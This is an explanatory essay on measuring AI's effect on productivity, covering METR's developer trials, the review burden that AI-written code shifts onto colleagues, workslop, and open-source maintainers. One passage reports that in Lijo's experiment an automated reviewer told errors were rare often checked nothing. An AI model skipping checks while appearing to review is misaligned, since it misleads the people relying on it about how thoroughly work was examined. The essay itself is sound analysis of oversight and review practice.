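METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, but METR believes the true savings were probably larger.

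Its main reason is that developers kept some of their work out of the trial. A growing number didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of 5%. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits.

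METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none. Others told METR they wrote more documentation or tests in one condition than in the other, so the finished work wasn't always comparable.

METR also considers time records unreliable for developers in the trial who worked with several agents. A developer may start an agent, spend 40 minutes on something else and then take 10 minutes to check the result. Recording 50 minutes would include the time spent on other work, while recording 10 would leave out any time lost switching between tasks.

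METR's progress report that month described a "material acceleration", which sounds firmer than the trial, which METR calls only very weak evidence about the size of the change. METR believes developers gained more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of conversations with them. That increase seems likely, especially since the tools had improved so much, but the trial doesn't show whether a manager should expect 5% or 50%.

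METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it assigns the tasks instead of letting developers choose them. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the condition, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

### Why people's own estimates are weak evidence

Workers' estimates of how much time they save can't replace a trial, although they are much easier to collect. Before starting, the developers in METR's first study expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually added 19%.

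A task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took them 119 minutes with AI. For that to be a 20% saving, the task would have had to take 149 minutes by hand, so they overestimated the unaided time by about half.

The developers were experienced and familiar with the work, and their forecasts matched fairly well which tasks would take longer than others. But no one can observe how long a task would have taken if they had done it the other way. A developer may remember how quickly the first draft appeared and forget the prompts that produced nothing useful. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which could make it feel faster. Outsiders did no better at predicting the result. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who expected average time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

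Surveys of office workers have the same problem, and their answers can also be ambiguous. When someone reports saving five hours a week with AI, they may or may not have already subtracted the time they spend checking its output. If a second question finds that they spend three hours a week checking, their net saving is five hours if they had already subtracted that time and two hours if they hadn't.

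Even with clear questions, the net time saved is a small difference between two uncertain guesses. If the gross saving in this example was really two and a half hours, the worker lost half an hour a week. A large sample won't fix this, since thousands of people can err in the same direction. Companies that sell AI tools or services also have an interest in how survey questions about time are worded and which results are highlighted.

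Surveys can still show what people do with the tools, where they feel they lose time and whether they would want to stop using them. METR's developers were reluctant to work without AI, which suggests that they valued it, perhaps for reasons other than speed. METR is optimistic that careful questions, combined with records of how people spend their time, could produce useful evidence.

### When the saving survives

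How much time delegation saves depends on how long checking and repair take compared with doing the work by hand. The table below shows the net saving as a share of the time the work would take by hand. It leaves out time spent specifying the task, waiting for the draft and integrating the result, and it assumes that the check finds every bad draft. Negative numbers mean that delegation takes longer.

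| Checking time, as a share of unaided time | 60% of drafts fail; repair is a full redo | 60% fail; repair takes a third as long | 20% fail; repair is a full redo | 20% fail; repair takes a third as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 70% | 70% | 83% |
| 27% (as in GDPval) | 13% | 53% | 53% | 66% |
| 50% | −10% | 30% | 30% | 43% |
| 80% | −40% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

The two middle columns are identical because cutting repair time to a third saves as much time as cutting the number of failed drafts to a third. A requester usually can't change how often a model fails, but can make repairs quicker by asking for a draft in sections that are easy to replace, or for code in small changes. By METR's rough figures, repairing AI-written code takes about a third to a half as long as doing the work unaided, which suggests that assuming a full redo is often too pessimistic.

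Checking code that has a good test suite takes a small share of the time it would take to write it unaided, but checking a report takes a large share if each claim needs research. If a full check would take longer than writing the work unaided, delegating it won't save time, however good the draft is, unless the requester checks less.

A requester who knows the subject can check the piece faster, but could also write it faster themselves. METR's developers are the clearest example. Someone new to the subject would take longer to write it, so delegating could save them more time, but they may also take longer to check it and miss more errors.

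Time spent giving instructions reduces the savings most when the task is short or done only once. A requester who spends 40 minutes explaining a one-hour task can save at most 20 minutes, before review is counted.

Four agents can work at once, but one requester still has to check their drafts. If each takes 30 minutes, the requester can check 16 in an eight-hour day, however quickly the agents produce them.

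## Review work that falls on colleagues and automated reviewers

A requester who can check only 16 drafts a day can send out more by leaving some for other people to check. The requester's time on a draft ends when it goes out, so it doesn't include the time the reader then spends on it.

Suppose an analyst saves 50 minutes by sending colleagues an AI-written report without checking it. Six of them each spend ten minutes more on it than they would have spent on a careful report, because they have to puzzle out a vague passage or look up a figure that seems wrong. Together they lose 60 minutes, so the firm is ten minutes worse off, although the analyst's own timesheet shows a saving. With n readers who each lose r minutes:

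firm's saving = sender's saving − n × r

If only one colleague reads the report, the firm still gains 40 minutes. A firm therefore has more reason to insist on checking when a document will have many readers, even though the sender saves the same time either way.

*AI Debt* (2026), a preprint, compares unchecked AI work to a debt that one person takes out and another often repays. Those who repay it, including judges, teachers, managers and clients, have to check, correct or reject what they receive. The paper argues that organisations should measure savings across a whole workflow, not only for the person using the AI.

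The best measurements of how much work moves to reviewers come from software, where platforms such as GitHub record who submitted each pull request, who reviewed it and when. Even there, studies often time the people who write the code but not the colleagues who review it, as in METR's developer trial.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the result using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

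The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Only part of the increase came from AI. To estimate that part, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI tools, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the true figure could be quite different.

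The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

The company also had more developers submitting work, so the total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, which doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer. Pull requests were also longer, so the published averages imply that changed lines per reviewer rose by a factor of roughly 2.4.

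The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The table below converts the human review figures into approximate numbers of pull requests, starting from 100 in early 2025.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Increase |
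|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

People therefore did more reviewing than before, but reviews with comments grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had little time for more detailed reviews, so most of the extra work went through with a silent approval or no human review. A silent approval can still follow a careful reading, since a good change may need no comment, and the records don't include reading time.

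Pull requests that received detailed review also took longer to finish. Before the surge, nine in ten of those with a written comment were finished within about 63 hours. This rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests fell in 2026, but mainly because more pull requests skipped detailed review.

### Why stable revert rates don't settle the question of quality

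If reviewers had let through much more bad code, developers should have had to undo more of it. At this company, reverts (pull requests that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times, while all pull requests per developer rose by 1.8 times.

The researchers also found that developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written pull request than after merging other pull requests. But they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same amount, so they may have just been busier.

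He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but give several reasons why they don't rule out a loss:

- The company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, and these may have been safer changes.
- When the total number of pull requests grows quickly, reverts can become a smaller share of it even if there are more of them.
- Reverts and quick fixes don't capture every defect or service failure, or code that becomes harder to maintain over the years.
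- The data didn't show whether a later fix changed the same files as the earlier pull request.

Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, more than new features or routine maintenance did. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old defects or new ones introduced by AI. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, which may take longer if fewer people have read the code.

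This company was a favourable place to use AI because it had many new projects and set no limits on AI use. Its spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. A company with older code might gain less, since AI's effect on output in this company's pre-2022 code was too small to distinguish from chance.

### More code than releases

Merged code may still not reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to measure how much of the extra code written with AI tools did. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

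| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for use) | 1.3 times |

In other words, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage (X) with human work, such as review (W). Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally, which is an assumption made here to keep the example simple, the output of a stage is:

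Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·W⁻³)^(−1/3)

When X and W both start at 1, doubling the code but not the human work raises Y to only 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it to only 1.26. Doubling both the code and the human work raises Y to 2.

Review may be only one of the things holding releases back, since people also have to decide what to build, test it and prepare it for users. Each release may also contain more changes than before, so counting releases could understate the improvement. The researchers had limited information about quality, and their data leave out software that companies use only internally.

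They found similar results in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen by varying amounts since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the additional apps weren't very good or people hadn't found them yet.

### Whether people review less in public projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. It compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

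People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. For those with signs of AI use, the rate was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. The rate clearly fell only for 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of pull requests, from about half in early 2024 to below 30% later. Among projects that were active throughout, it fell less, to about 40%.

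By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests that used AI and 46% for the others. Regular contributors were typically submitting 2.8 times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over more code. The detailed reviews at the company with the target followed a similar pattern. Wordier code could also lower the rate, because the same change would take more lines.

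In another set of public projects, human review became more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, this share had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for human-written pull requests.

However, this comparison depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked for it. The equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. If that developer counts as the code's author rather than a reviewer, they have only checked their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice determines whether independent review is more or less common for agents' work than for people's.

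### What takes reviewers longer

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. 56% said keeping up with reviews was harder than before AI-written code, and 22% said it was easier.

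Some of the extra work seems to come from authors who haven't read what they are submitting. Of the respondents, 49% said authors were more often unable to explain a change, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee described coaching an author's AI system through review comments, but the system still failed. A reviewer who does this is doing part of the requester's job, including specifying the task.

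Reviewers used to read an experienced colleague's code less closely than a beginner's, but they can no longer tell how much of it the colleague wrote or read. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as they would an intern's. Another complained about pressure from authors: "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

AI has improved some parts of the job. Respondents less often found descriptions missing context they needed or saw the same mistakes across pull requests. Most (71%) said they now paid more attention to design and purpose, which is probably a better use of an expert's time than looking for formatting errors.

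These are people's impressions, and only 9% of those invited took part. People with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to answer.

### How much automated reviewers help

An automated reviewer is a program that reads a pull request and posts comments on it, usually within minutes. It can save a human reviewer some searching, but someone still has to decide which comments are right. Suppose it posts ten comments and three are useful. If the author needs two minutes to judge each one, the other seven waste 14 minutes. That is worthwhile only if finding the three problems another way would have taken longer.

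In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared public pull requests where only automated reviewers commented with those where only people did. None of the pull requests had a formal decision from a reviewer.

| Outcome | Only automated reviewers (281) | Only human reviewers (1,176) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 45.2% | 68.4% |
| Closed without merging | 34.9% | 21.6% |
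| Still open | 19.9% | 10.0% |

They then examined the 98 pull requests in the first group that had closed without merging. In 60% of these, at most about 30% of the comments raised an important problem. For 12 of the 13 review programs, on average less than 60% of comments were useful.

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that poor comments contribute substantially to abandonment, but their evidence is weak. They didn't examine the comments on merged pull requests, which might have been just as poor. The absence of a human reviewer may also mean that no maintainer was interested in the change, which no automated comment would have fixed. They identified useful comments partly by searching for keywords, so they could have missed good advice that was phrased differently.

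They also cite an analysis in which authors acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from automated reviewers. Some of the ignored comments may have been correct, but they did not improve the code.

At the multinational company, 82% of survey respondents had used AI for review themselves, and 93% had seen a review program comment on pull requests they were reviewing. Most thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet people with more experience of AI review did not have less difficulty keeping up by any of the four measures Newman and colleagues tried. Those who had used it themselves reported slightly more difficulty.

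Interviewees described turning to AI review because they had too many reviews, which would explain why its users have more difficulty. A heavily loaded reviewer might be even further behind without it, so the survey doesn't show that AI review slows people down. But it also provides no evidence that AI review solves the problem, and METR's trial found that developers' feeling of working faster isn't reliable.

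Respondents' complaints suggest what takes up the time. Of the respondents, 54% said that AI comments missed important problems at least half the time, and 53% said the comments were too long or complex at least half the time, while 28% said they were often hard or slow to verify. In addition, 46% often worried that relying on AI had made their own review inadequate.

An automated reviewer can also check work less carefully than its user expects. In Lijo's experiment, an automated reviewer that was told errors were rare often checked nothing. A company that counts automated reviews can report 84% coverage without knowing how thoroughly the program examined the code.

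### Office work that colleagues have to fix

Office documents rarely have a formal review stage, so the recipient may be the first person to read an AI-written memo properly. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States for *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. In the previous month, 40% had received workslop, and recipients said each incident took just under two hours to deal with, on average.

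If that figure is right, the organisation loses nearly an hour overall when a sender saves an hour by producing workslop. But the researchers didn't observe this work. Recipients estimated the time from memory, and bad incidents are probably easier to remember than minor ones. Recipients also had to judge whether AI had produced what they received, and could have blamed it for a colleague's ordinary carelessness. The researchers came from Stanford University and BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers and so had a commercial interest in the subject.

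People also wrote poor memos before AI. To measure the extra time AI adds, researchers would need to know how long the same recipients spent fixing colleagues' work before AI, or compare similar teams with and without it. The 40% figure shows that many people believe they have received workslop, but the two-hour estimate is too uncertain to subtract from a measured time saving.

### Volunteers who review strangers' work

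A company employs both the author and the reviewer, so it can balance one person's time against the other's. Open-source maintainers often review strangers' work without pay. A stranger can generate a bad submission in minutes and lose almost nothing if the maintainer rejects it, but the maintainer has to read enough of it to know that it is bad.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, described this problem in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025). curl paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. Three or four people examined each report, usually for at least half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the reports that year were AI slop, and only about 5% of all reports described a genuine flaw. At three people and half an hour each, the team would spend about 30 person-hours reviewing reports for every genuine flaw.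 Much of that time went on mistaken reports written by people rather than AI. curl ended the rewards in January 2026.

Other projects have restricted the use of AI itself. The Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from Debian, another Linux distribution, and from the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request.

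A ban is hard to enforce because maintainers often can't tell how someone wrote the code. It can also exclude good work from people who used AI carefully. Ending a reward avoids both problems, since maintainers don't have to guess who used AI, but it may discourage skilled people from looking for flaws. Requiring human review protects users but doesn't, on its own, reduce the maintainers' workload.

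### How teams adapt

These studies cover a period when teams were still changing how they worked, so the present burden may not last. The tools that produce the extra code can also explain it, test it and remove simple errors before a person sees it. Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes to their teams' practices had helped most.

| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Ranked it among the two most helpful |
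|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their aims and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down knowledge that people usually carry in their heads | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors ask for review only once the work is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
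| Managers assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

The two most popular practices move work back to the author, who usually knows what the change is meant to do. Suppose an author needs 10 minutes to find and fix a misunderstanding, but a reviewer would need 25 minutes to work out the purpose of the change and explain what is wrong. If the author does the check, the team saves 15 minutes. But the author saves 10 fewer minutes by using AI, so a manager who measures only authors' time would think the practice had made things worse.

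Reviewers have adapted too, with 57% now choosing which parts of a pull request to concentrate on. This should help most when they can identify the risky parts in advance, as Argonaut did with its menus. If they choose badly, they may miss a serious problem in a change that looked routine.

The rankings show which practices developers found helpful, but nobody tested whether these practices reduced hours or defects. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. Companies should also decide in advance which changes can go without human review. However, a target for the number of reviews could backfire like a target for pull requests, because reviewers can meet it by approving changes without comment.

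Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test for companies that build advanced AI. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause development of it, and any release that depended on it, until they could. The auditor would need to check only a random sample. If the people responsible couldn't adequately explain a quarter of the company's work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one piece they couldn't explain. If the share were 5%, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. No company has tried the method, and preparing for each audit would take time from experts who could otherwise be reviewing code.
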